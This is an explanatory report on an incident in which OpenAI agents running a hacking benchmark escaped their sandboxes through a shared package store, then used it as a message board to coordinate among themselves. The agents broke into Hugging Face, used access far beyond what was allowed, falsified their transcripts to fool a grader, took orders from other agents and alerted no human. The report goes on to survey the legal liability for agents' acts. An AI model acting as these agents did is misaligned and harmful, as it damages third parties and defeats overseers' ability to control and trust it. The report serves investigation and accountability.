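On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to break in, and their instructions ruled out the shortcuts they were looking for. But they had been giving one another work for days, and OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May. OpenAI still had more than a thousand transcripts when it discovered the break-in, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator deleted the machine that held that agent's transcripts.

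### Warnings from May to July

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task names a weakness in a program, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string called the flag. OpenAI ran the test with its usual safeguards against hacking switched off, to measure the most its models could do. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. But they could all reach one shared service, an internal store of software packages.

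In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traces the trouble to training runs that spring. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that needed files it could not reach. It tried to get out through the package store and failed, but left a file there. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board. Around that time an OpenAI team noticed instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board. OpenAI does not say what the team did in response.

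On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to the run. They saw that agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents' traffic brought the store down late on 4 July. Responders then discovered that agents had taken it over. They rebuilt it and closed the weaknesses they knew about.

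OpenAI also paused a number of evaluations and approved a restart on 7 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. By OpenAI's log, agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC). The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined had begun about three hours before.

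| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew | Who decided | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using the board, and there had been forbidden internet access | An internal team | Not stated |
| 27 June | Agents were using the store as a message board and a way into the network | On-call response staff | Advised that the run could continue |
| 5–6 July | Agents had taken control of the store | Incident responders | Rebuilt the store and closed known weaknesses |
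| 7 July | The rebuilt store was running | Not stated | Restarted the tests |
| 17 July | Someone had broken into Hugging Face | Not stated | Asked whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems | Incident responders | Stopped the tests |

OpenAI says that when responders repaired the store, the leaders of incident response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Yet OpenAI's on-call staff had identified the board more than a week earlier.

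### The intrusion and its discovery

Agents set up a new board on 8 July. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automated grader to check their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. They began looking for ways to fool this grader and broke into Hugging Face, which some of them hoped held information about it. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI was not running such a check. If so, the agents could have passed without the break-in by submitting the flags they already had.

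On 10 July an agent with the handle 38148c found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and posted them on the board. The next day agents extracted data from Hugging Face's servers and then ran their own commands there. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production machines and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out that day and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted the company as a customer worried about its own data.

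On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert that agents were again breaking into the company's package store. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and that it had found the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

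### Assignments between agents

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 of them used the new board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

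The agent that started the board had an impossible task. On the morning of 9 July another agent, with the same task and a much larger budget, asked for the first agent's notes and took over its projects. The second agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had received work that originated with the coordinator, directly or through other agents. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be from 17 to 48 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval).

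The coordinator also appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin the agents' own tasks but might reveal something about the grader. When one agent tried to put off an experiment it had agreed to, another wrote that the result would help hundreds and added, "please honor commit". The reluctant agent's reasoning text ends with a decision to go ahead.

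These messages read like orders, but the coordinator had no authority over the other agents and none to pass on to them. OpenAI had given each agent a mandate only for its own task. The agents may have complied because of their training. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and it believes this habit carried over to improvised channels.

The attack on Hugging Face did not begin with an order from the coordinator. The search for credentials seems to have started with a post by the agent that had set up the board. Agent 38148c took up the search, probably at the request of a different agent, and others organised the attack once it was under way. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It identified an assignment or a division of labour as a motive for only 25 of them, but an interest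 in the grader as a motive for 97. Most of these agents therefore seem to have joined on their own initiative, for a purpose they shared with the rest of the board.

The agents also had trouble keeping track of who had authorised what. They adopted conventions such as HOLD and VETO to protect shared work, with mixed results. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about forty seconds to object and then went ahead. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had mistakenly posted under another agent's name and triggered an action. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, and at least 19 had published keys by the end of the day. But at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

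### Knowing and refusing

The original instructions told each agent to use only the named weakness and warned that any other method would fail. Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote in its reasoning text, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task. But they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it is unclear how many of the 700 agents understood that the attack was out of scope.

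Refusals were rare. One agent that came across the attack judged it malicious and stayed out. Another had a stolen key that could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and chose not to use it that way, but kept using other stolen credentials. A third asked the board for permission to email a researcher and request access to a private dataset. 38148c vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the agent obeyed. This was apparently the same 38148c that had found the exposed credentials the attack relied on, so it objected to misleading a person despite having helped with the break-in.

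No agent is known to have alerted a human. A scan of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. One noticed exposed credentials and decided that reporting them was not its task, and others posted their concerns on the message board instead. Unlike an employee who discovers a colleague's fraud and can usually tell a manager, the agents had no obvious way to report a problem, and none looked for one.

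### Three reconstructions

| Investigator | Main evidence | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 17,600 actions by the intruders | The agents' instructions, reasoning text and message board |
| OpenAI | Its own logs, transcripts and training records | Activity lost when sandboxes reset |
| METR and Redwood Research | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | Training, the decisions of OpenAI's staff, and almost everything before 7 July or after 13 July |

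Hugging Face could establish what the intruders had done to its systems and when, but could not tell from its own records whether a person had directed them. Determining that requires the agents' inputs and reasoning text, which OpenAI held.

OpenAI had access to the most information, including the training runs, but it was investigating itself. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. OpenAI's report concentrates on technical lessons, and the company is still separately reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing.

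The METR and Redwood account by Wijk and colleagues differs from OpenAI's on credentials and motive. OpenAI counts 14 Hugging Face credentials among those found on 10 July, whereas Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones. OpenAI says the agents were trying to steal solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think most wanted to learn how the grader worked. They used an AI system to classify 100 agents by main motive. About 60 per cent were classified as seeking information about the grader, and about 30 per cent as seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications closely, and an agent could want a transcript for either purpose, so both motives probably played a part.

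Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. At first they had only transcripts that OpenAI had selected, about 285 by the end of the first visit. These turned out to contain roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. For the third visit OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200, chosen with a simple text search. To test this larger collection, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and traced 99 to an agent whose transcript they had. They learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of the transcripts. If they had stopped after the two days originally planned, they would have published without knowing this.

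### How independent were METR and Redwood?

OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions to examine, including one that OpenAI had asked to add about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the public version. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning text, compared with over a hundred in the private version, and cut some details of how the research model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. They did not see OpenAI's report in advance, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

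The investigation's independence is open to dispute. The investigators took no fee, spoke at some length with nine of OpenAI's researchers and kept asking for more data until they got it. However, they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and METR depends on good relations with AI companies. They acknowledge in a footnote that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents affected their judgement in drafting and in negotiating redactions, but say they stand by their conclusions. METR's edition describes Greenblatt as a Redwood employee contracting with METR, while on Redwood's website Wijk and colleagues call him Redwood's chief scientist. Both can be true, but the second description makes it clearer that a senior figure from another organisation took part.

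The free access is the weaker objection, because the investigators needed it to read OpenAI's own data. The limits on scope are more serious, because under them the investigators could criticise the agents but not examine the people who had let the runs continue. The Air Force inspector in Lavelle's case was similarly unable to question the men in Washington. The public has little more than OpenAI's own account of what its staff decided in June and July.

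The investigators also relied heavily on AI analysis, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is roughly a short word), far more than three people could read in six days. They gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. These analysis agents missed a large amount of data in one early chart and invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out. Errors of this kind would probably make the attacking agents look better than they were.

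### Transcripts that were partly false

Agents tried to falsify their own transcripts because they thought the grader would read them. Wijk and colleagues found 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those they examined, in which the recorded command or result did not match what had happened on the machine. The true number is probably somewhat higher, since their scan missed at least one known case. All the falsifications they found were small, obvious tests. Skilful ones would be harder to detect, so finding none is only moderately reassuring.

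OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the altered results that Wijk and colleagues found in transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both can be true if the graders and monitors use different logs.

Transcripts are valuable partly because software writes them as events happen, but here the agents had a reason to change the record and had found a way to change parts of it. They showed little interest in changing their reasoning text, so it still contains many admissions that the attack was out of bounds. Similarly, in 1972 an accurate account of Lavelle's strikes survived alongside the false one. Investigators who doubt a command in a transcript can check it against the reasoning text, other agents' posts and Hugging Face's own logs, which are valuable because OpenAI did not control them.

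Some of the record was also lost by accident, because sandboxes sometimes reset themselves and erased the agent's recent activity from its transcript. Wijk and colleagues estimate that these resets erased 3 to 4 per cent of the record of what the agents did after finding the board. Two of the 100 messages in their sample came from an agent that later noticed its own posts but could not remember sending them.

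### Measuring how much of a chain survives

When agents pass work to one another, a log may record which agent acted but not which one asked it to. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of this problem. Each relevant action has a true chain of responsibility, which runs from the executor (whoever carried out the action) back to the principal who started the work. An auditor follows the chain in the log, starting with the executor, and stops at the first missing party.

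attribution completeness = number of actions with the whole chain recovered ÷ number of relevant actions

attribution chain depth = total number of parties recovered ÷ number of relevant actions

Here is an invented log of ten actions. In some, an agent works on its own task for the operator. In others, it has received work from a coordinator, directly or through a recruiter.

| Action | True chain | Parties in the chain | Parties recovered |
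|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | agent, operator | 2 each | 2 each |
| 5–6 | agent, coordinator, operator | 3 each | 3 each |
| 7 | agent, coordinator, operator | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | agent, recruiter, coordinator, operator | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | agent, recruiter, coordinator, operator | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | agent, recruiter, coordinator, operator | 4 | 1 |

The log contains the whole chain for actions 1 to 6 and action 8, so attribution completeness is 7 ÷ 10, or 0.7. The recovered parties add up to 8 + 6 + 1 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 22, so attribution chain depth is 22 ÷ 10, or 2.2. For action 10, the log includes the agent, the coordinator and the operator but omits the recruiter. Only the agent counts, because the chain breaks immediately after the agent.

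A depth of 2.2 means little without the true average, which is 2.9 here. The completeness score also makes the log look better than it is, because the log has the whole chain for only three of the six actions that involved delegation between agents. A system can score well because most of its actions are routine, even if its log is incomplete for the actions people will argue about.

Both measures require someone to know the true chain, so they are better suited to testing a logging system in advance than to settling a dispute. They also count parties without recording what passed between them, so a log could score a perfect 1.0 for completeness and still not show whether the coordinator gave an order, set a goal or made a suggestion. A forged entry could also count as recovered, because Nian and colleagues assess the integrity of the record separately.

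When hundreds of agents read the same message board, there may be no single chain. For such cases, Nian and colleagues would recover the relevant part of a network whose links show where one agent's output influenced another's action. Wijk and colleagues did not calculate either measure, but they traced 99 of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them, which recovered the first party in each chain. Their sample of 30 runs gives a rough idea of how often the coordinator was further back in the chain.

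### Who contributed what

OpenAI was the developer and the operator. It ran tens of thousands of agents with the safeguards off, gave some of them enough budget to work for days and let them all use one package store. Measuring dangerous abilities is a good reason to switch safeguards off, but it is also a reason to contain the agents more tightly. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its models could be more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym when run with the instructions and software it uses in its products. If that is right, the attack depended heavily on how OpenAI had set up the agents.

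**Impossible tasks.** The creators of ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. In OpenAI's own tests, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

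But an impossible task did not force an agent to cheat. If OpenAI spread the tasks evenly over as few as 20,000 agents, about 4,400 agents had a task that no model has solved, and most of those agents never used the board. Agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join the board. The tasks' creators had not made them impossible on purpose, and had warned that some might be.

OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the kind of behaviour that led to the attack. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and was rewarded for the result. In a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings and shared information they were not supposed to share. The rewards resemble the bonus that the wholesale firm's owner might have promised her clerk.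 OpenAI did not intend to reward such behaviour, but it designed the rewards and could have checked what they were encouraging.

The research model had also trained during the weeks when the first message board and the route to the internet were open. The failure to act on the warnings of May and June therefore left a weakness in place and probably gave the model practice in using it. This rests on OpenAI's own account, which is credible because the admission is embarrassing, though a fault in training is less embarrassing than a bad decision by a manager.

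Under these conditions, one agent refused to take part, a few set limits, and hundreds carried on, including some whose reasoning text acknowledged that the attack was out of scope. The agents' choices were among the causes of the intrusion, whether or not it makes sense to blame software for them.

The people who let the runs continue had the clearest opportunity to prevent the attack. On 27 June the on-call staff knew that agents were communicating through the store and using it to get into the network. They did not know that Hugging Face would be a target, and they may have seen the scanning as normal behaviour in a hacking test. That excuse is weaker for the restart of 7 July, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had seized administrator control of a system they were only supposed to download software from. It repaired the system and then gave agents the same test and access to the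 same kind of store.

OpenAI's leaders may not have known about the message board, but they could have found out from their responders before the restart was approved. OpenAI has not said who approved it. The company says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

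## How law assigns the acts of AI agents

Hugging Face cannot sue the AI agents that broke into its servers, because an AI agent is not a legal person. It owns nothing, and no court can fine or jail it. Anyone it harms has to find a person or company to hold liable, and there are usually several candidates. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's survey, lists the developer, the vendor that turned the model into a product, the business that gave the agent access and a task, and the employee who started it, perhaps without telling anyone.

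The hardest cases involve an act that nobody requested. Suppose the wholesale firm has replaced its clerk with an AI agent, and the owner tells it to get the overdue accounts paid. The agent emails the false claim about the shopkeeper to the shopkeeper's bank, and his shop closes. The shopkeeper has several possible legal routes to compensation, but each has a weak point when no human chose the act.

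### What the shopkeeper would have to prove

He could argue that the email was the owner's own act and that the agent was only her instrument. Dickinson Wright points out that agency law treats a program as a tool, so a firm cannot claim that its software was acting for its own purposes. This approach works well for contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, an "electronic agent" can bind a firm to a deal that no human reviewed. It works less well for wrongs that depend on a state of mind. A court could treat the email as the owner's and still find that she had not lied, because she did not know about it.

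With a human clerk, the shopkeeper could have relied on vicarious liability if he showed that the clerk was an employee and had committed a legal wrong against him in the course of employment. With an AI agent, the claim would fail even if a court were willing to call the agent an employee. The firm's liability derives from the employee's, and software cannot commit a legal wrong because it has no legal duties. Oddly, the firm might therefore have to pay for a letter it had forbidden its clerk to write, yet escape vicarious liability for the same letter from an agent on which it had placed no limits.

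Vicarious liability still applies when a human delegate was careless. If an employee gave an AI agent access to the firm's email without setting any limits, the firm can be liable for that employee's negligence. A claim against OpenAI over Hugging Face could take this form, and the human delegates would be the staff who let the tests continue. A company can also be a delegate. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that the vendor of AI hiring software, rather than the software itself, was the employer's agent and was therefore liable for discrimination.

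A negligence claim does not require the delegate to have done wrong. The shopkeeper would have to prove that the firm or the developer owed him a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Foreseeability is harder to prove the stranger the agent's behaviour. He would also need to know what precautions the defendant had taken, and most of that evidence is in the defendant's files. Courts also often restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. Hugging Face would have a stronger case on foreseeability, because OpenAI's staff had weeks of warning before the attack.

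Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, in principle without proof of carelessness. In practice, American claimants who challenge a product's design often have to show that a reasonable alternative was available, which involves much of the same argument as a negligence claim. Whether software counts as a product is also unsettled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product claims against a chatbot company proceed. Product liability would probably not help the shopkeeper, because it mainly covers injury and damaged property rather than lost business.

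Computer-crime statutes cover break-ins, and some let victims sue. The main American one is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a claimant must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The intent requirement is the difficult one. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, reports that the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that current law is poorly suited to hacking that no human intended.

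Two lawsuits against OpenAI are likely to test these limits. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws. It argues that OpenAI cannot escape the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it". That is a good reply to anyone who blames the software, but it does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-ins. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, relying on consumer protection law. That case can focus on how the company describes and releases its products, so it depends less on who intended a particular intrusion.

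### Moffatt v. Air Canada

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not give this discount after travel. Moffatt flew and applied for the refund, but Air Canada refused. He had kept a screenshot of the chat, and took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

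Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The separate-entity wording was his description of the airline's defence, though later accounts often attribute it to the airline itself.

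In February 2024 Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. That claim required a duty of care, a misleading statement made carelessly, and a customer who reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer. The chatbot was part of its website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Rivers also saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

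The decision is sound, but its reach is limited. The tribunal's rulings do not bind other courts, and Air Canada gave Rivers no information about how the chatbot worked, so he inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and the page that contradicted it. That finding might have been harder to make against a company that produced test results for its chatbot.

More importantly, the chatbot was doing what the airline had put it there to do. Moffatt asked about fares, and it gave a wrong answer. The tribunal did not have to consider a chatbot that, say, wrote to Moffatt's employer without being asked. The decision also does little to help a stranger like the shopkeeper, because it was his bank that relied on the false email. Dickinson Wright expects American courts to reach the same result. That is plausible for what a company's chatbot tells its customers, but not necessarily for everything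 an agent does to other people.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The American case concerned a task that users had requested but the website's owner had forbidden. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an AI agent called the Assistant that can shop for users. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to add a label to the browser's requests that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent. Amazon sued in November 2025, and the following March a district judge granted a preliminary injunction (a temporary order pending trial) barring the Assistant from using password-protected parts of the store.

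The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026, holding that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the CFAA or its Californian counterpart. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges read that as a person. They concluded that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), so it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers.

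This conclusion depended on how the product worked:

1. A user asks the Assistant to find or buy something on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The user's browser carries them out and communicates with Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. That distinguished the case from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the same court had held a company liable after its own systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They feared that, on Amazon's reading of the statute, ordinary people could commit a crime by using an AI browser.

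The court's reading of "access" is reasonable, since someone who guides a visitor through a building by telephone has not entered it. But whose computer sent the request is a poor guide to who is responsible for the visit more broadly, because Perplexity's servers worked out how to navigate the site. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested a different analogy, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence.

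The judges also did not decide what happens when an agent visits a site that its user never mentioned. In a passage quoted in *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026), the court stressed that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it needs direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity. If an agent asked to find cheap shoes broke into a shop's customer database, nobody might be liable under the statute. The agent would still not be a person, the user might count as having accessed the database but would not have done so intentionally, and the developer might not have intended it either. Another judge at the hearing, John Hinderaker, asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. The court did not need to answer him, because Perplexity's users had meant to visit Amazon.

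In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, there was no outside user between OpenAI and its agents, so a court could more easily find that OpenAI itself had accessed the servers. Cooley notes that the result could change if the agent had more autonomy or if the company's servers contacted the website directly. But Hugging Face would still have to prove that the access was intentional, which is hard when the instructions ruled out the shortcut that led to it.

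Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, thinks the ruling will make courts examine what an AI company does to help its users. At some point that help will make the company the legally relevant actor, but nobody yet knows where that point is. He also asks what the decision means for users, since they are now the ones doing the accessing. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate its own customers through its terms of service.

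Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from its own servers, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). If the court misunderstood how the product worked, that would matter a good deal, because its reasoning depended on those details.

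The district judge indicated in November that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Such a claim would avoid the puzzle about software, since the employees are people. On 1 December the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet given a final judgment on the merits.

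### The Medicare portal and the duty to tell

Amazon knew whom to sue, but the victim of an unrequested intrusion may not know that it happened, let alone whose agent did it. One such intrusion, in June 2026, was into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Dickinson Wright describes the target as a government website containing health information and lists the case alongside OpenAI's intrusions.

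When an AI agent breaks into an organisation's systems, three duties matter: to discover the intrusion, to notify the people affected, and to answer for it. Australian privacy law deals mostly with notification. An organisation that suspects a serious breach of personal information it holds must assess it, normally within 30 days. If serious harm is likely, it must notify the regulator and the people at risk. This duty falls on whoever holds the information, which here is the organisation attacked. The company that ran the agent has the transcripts and could explain far more, but it may have no such duty unless it also ends up holding the data, for instance because the agent copied patient records to the company's storage.

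American law has a similar gap. Ohm told the senators that AI companies have no legal duty to report when someone hacks their most advanced models or hostile groups exploit them. California has required large developers to report some safety incidents since January 2026, but its definition of an incident mostly concerns death, injury or catastrophic risk, so an agent's quiet access to a health database might not qualify. OpenAI says it has notified "dozens of third parties" about what its agents did, but a less forthcoming company could have waited to see whether anyone noticed.

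If the law only required companies to report intrusions, a company could avoid having anything to report by not monitoring its agents, much as the wholesale firm's owner avoided hearing about the letter. A better rule would require an operator to monitor any agent that can reach outside systems, keep its transcripts, and promptly tell a system's owner when it finds an intrusion.

The third duty, to answer, depends on the other two. Once a lawsuit begins, a court can order an operator to hand over transcripts, but the victim has to identify a defendant first. By then the operator may have deleted the transcripts, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Chris Painter, the president of METR, urged senators to seek more public information about unwanted agent behaviour and how well safeguards work.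 That information would help other companies prevent similar incidents, but a victim needs the transcript of the agent that harmed them.

### When a contractor runs the test

Responsibility is harder to divide when one company trains the model and another runs it. For example, AI developers hire Irregular, a security company, to test their models' hacking ability. Irregular is the operator in these tests. Neither the developer nor Irregular wants the agent to attack anyone outside the test, and each controls only some of the precautions.

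The tester typically builds the environment, decides which systems the agent can reach and watches the runs. If it leaves an internet connection open by mistake, it is the obvious defendant in a negligence claim. The developer decides which model to supply and whether to switch off its safeguards. It also knows things about the model's training that the tester may not. If the developer knew that the model was unusually persistent and had escaped from earlier tests, but said nothing, it was careless too, even if the tester's mistake let the agent out.

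Hiring an outside company can also change who is vicariously liable. In common-law countries such as the United States, an employer is liable for its employees' negligence, but a client is generally not liable for an independent contractor's. A client may still be liable if the work is unusually dangerous or if it chose the contractor carelessly. A court might consider it unusually dangerous to test a capable hacking agent without safeguards. The law on this is unsettled, so a developer can't be sure that outsourcing the test will protect it from liability.

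The contract between the two companies can settle who finally bears the cost, but it cannot remove an outsider's claim against either. It is more useful for preventing the accident, because it can specify who checks the network before a run starts, who must stop the run, and who calls the owner of any system the agent reaches. Without those terms, each company may believe the other is watching, and an investigator will later find two partial records.

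### New rules for autonomous acts

Legislators in California, Washington and Brussels have each addressed a different part of the problem.

| Measure | What it changes | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Removes the defence that an AI acted autonomously | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Would extend US hacking law to some operators and developers | Announced on 1 October; still a proposal on 9 November |
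| EU Product Liability Directive | Makes software makers liable for defects without proof of carelessness | Adopted in 2024; national rules due by 9 December |

Under AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law would have barred Air Canada's defence if the airline had raised it in a Californian court in 2026.

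AB 316 stops a defendant from blaming the software, but it creates no new ground for a claim and preserves other defences, including those about causation and foreseeability. The wholesale firm could not argue that its agent had sent the email by itself, but it could use much the same facts to argue that no reasonable owner would have foreseen such an email. A claimant who cannot prove fault is therefore no better off under the law.

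Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make operators liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that their agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations.

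The developer's test is clearer and avoids the problem of intent. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, since it was measuring their ability to do so. The case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable, which is what people disagree about.

The test for operators is less satisfactory because the summary's wording requires the agent itself to be reckless. Recklessness normally means consciously disregarding a risk, and it is unclear how a court would find that in software. Hawley had earlier written that users would be liable when they "deploy the agents in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. That version makes more sense because liability would depend on what the human knew and did. Congress should settle the point in the bill's text, especially as Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.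 The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not help the shopkeeper or Scott Shambaugh.

Two other American proposals cover matters this bill omits. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), the AI LEAD Act, addresses developers' and deployers' liability for harm, and unconscionable limits on liability. A draft from Senator Warner's office (2026) would require AI agents to act with a duty of loyalty to their users. This is the central duty of agency law, but it protects the principal rather than the people the agent deals with.

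The EU directive does the most for injured consumers. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts must take into account the product's ability to keep learning after release, and according to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely.

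Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damaged property or the loss of data they do not use professionally. Hugging Face could not use it, and the shopkeeper could not use it for his lost trade. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it makes manufacturers liable rather than businesses that merely use an agent. A manufacturer can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence could matter a lot when an agent's behaviour is unprecedented, though member states may remove it.

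### Contracts that put the customer in charge of the risk

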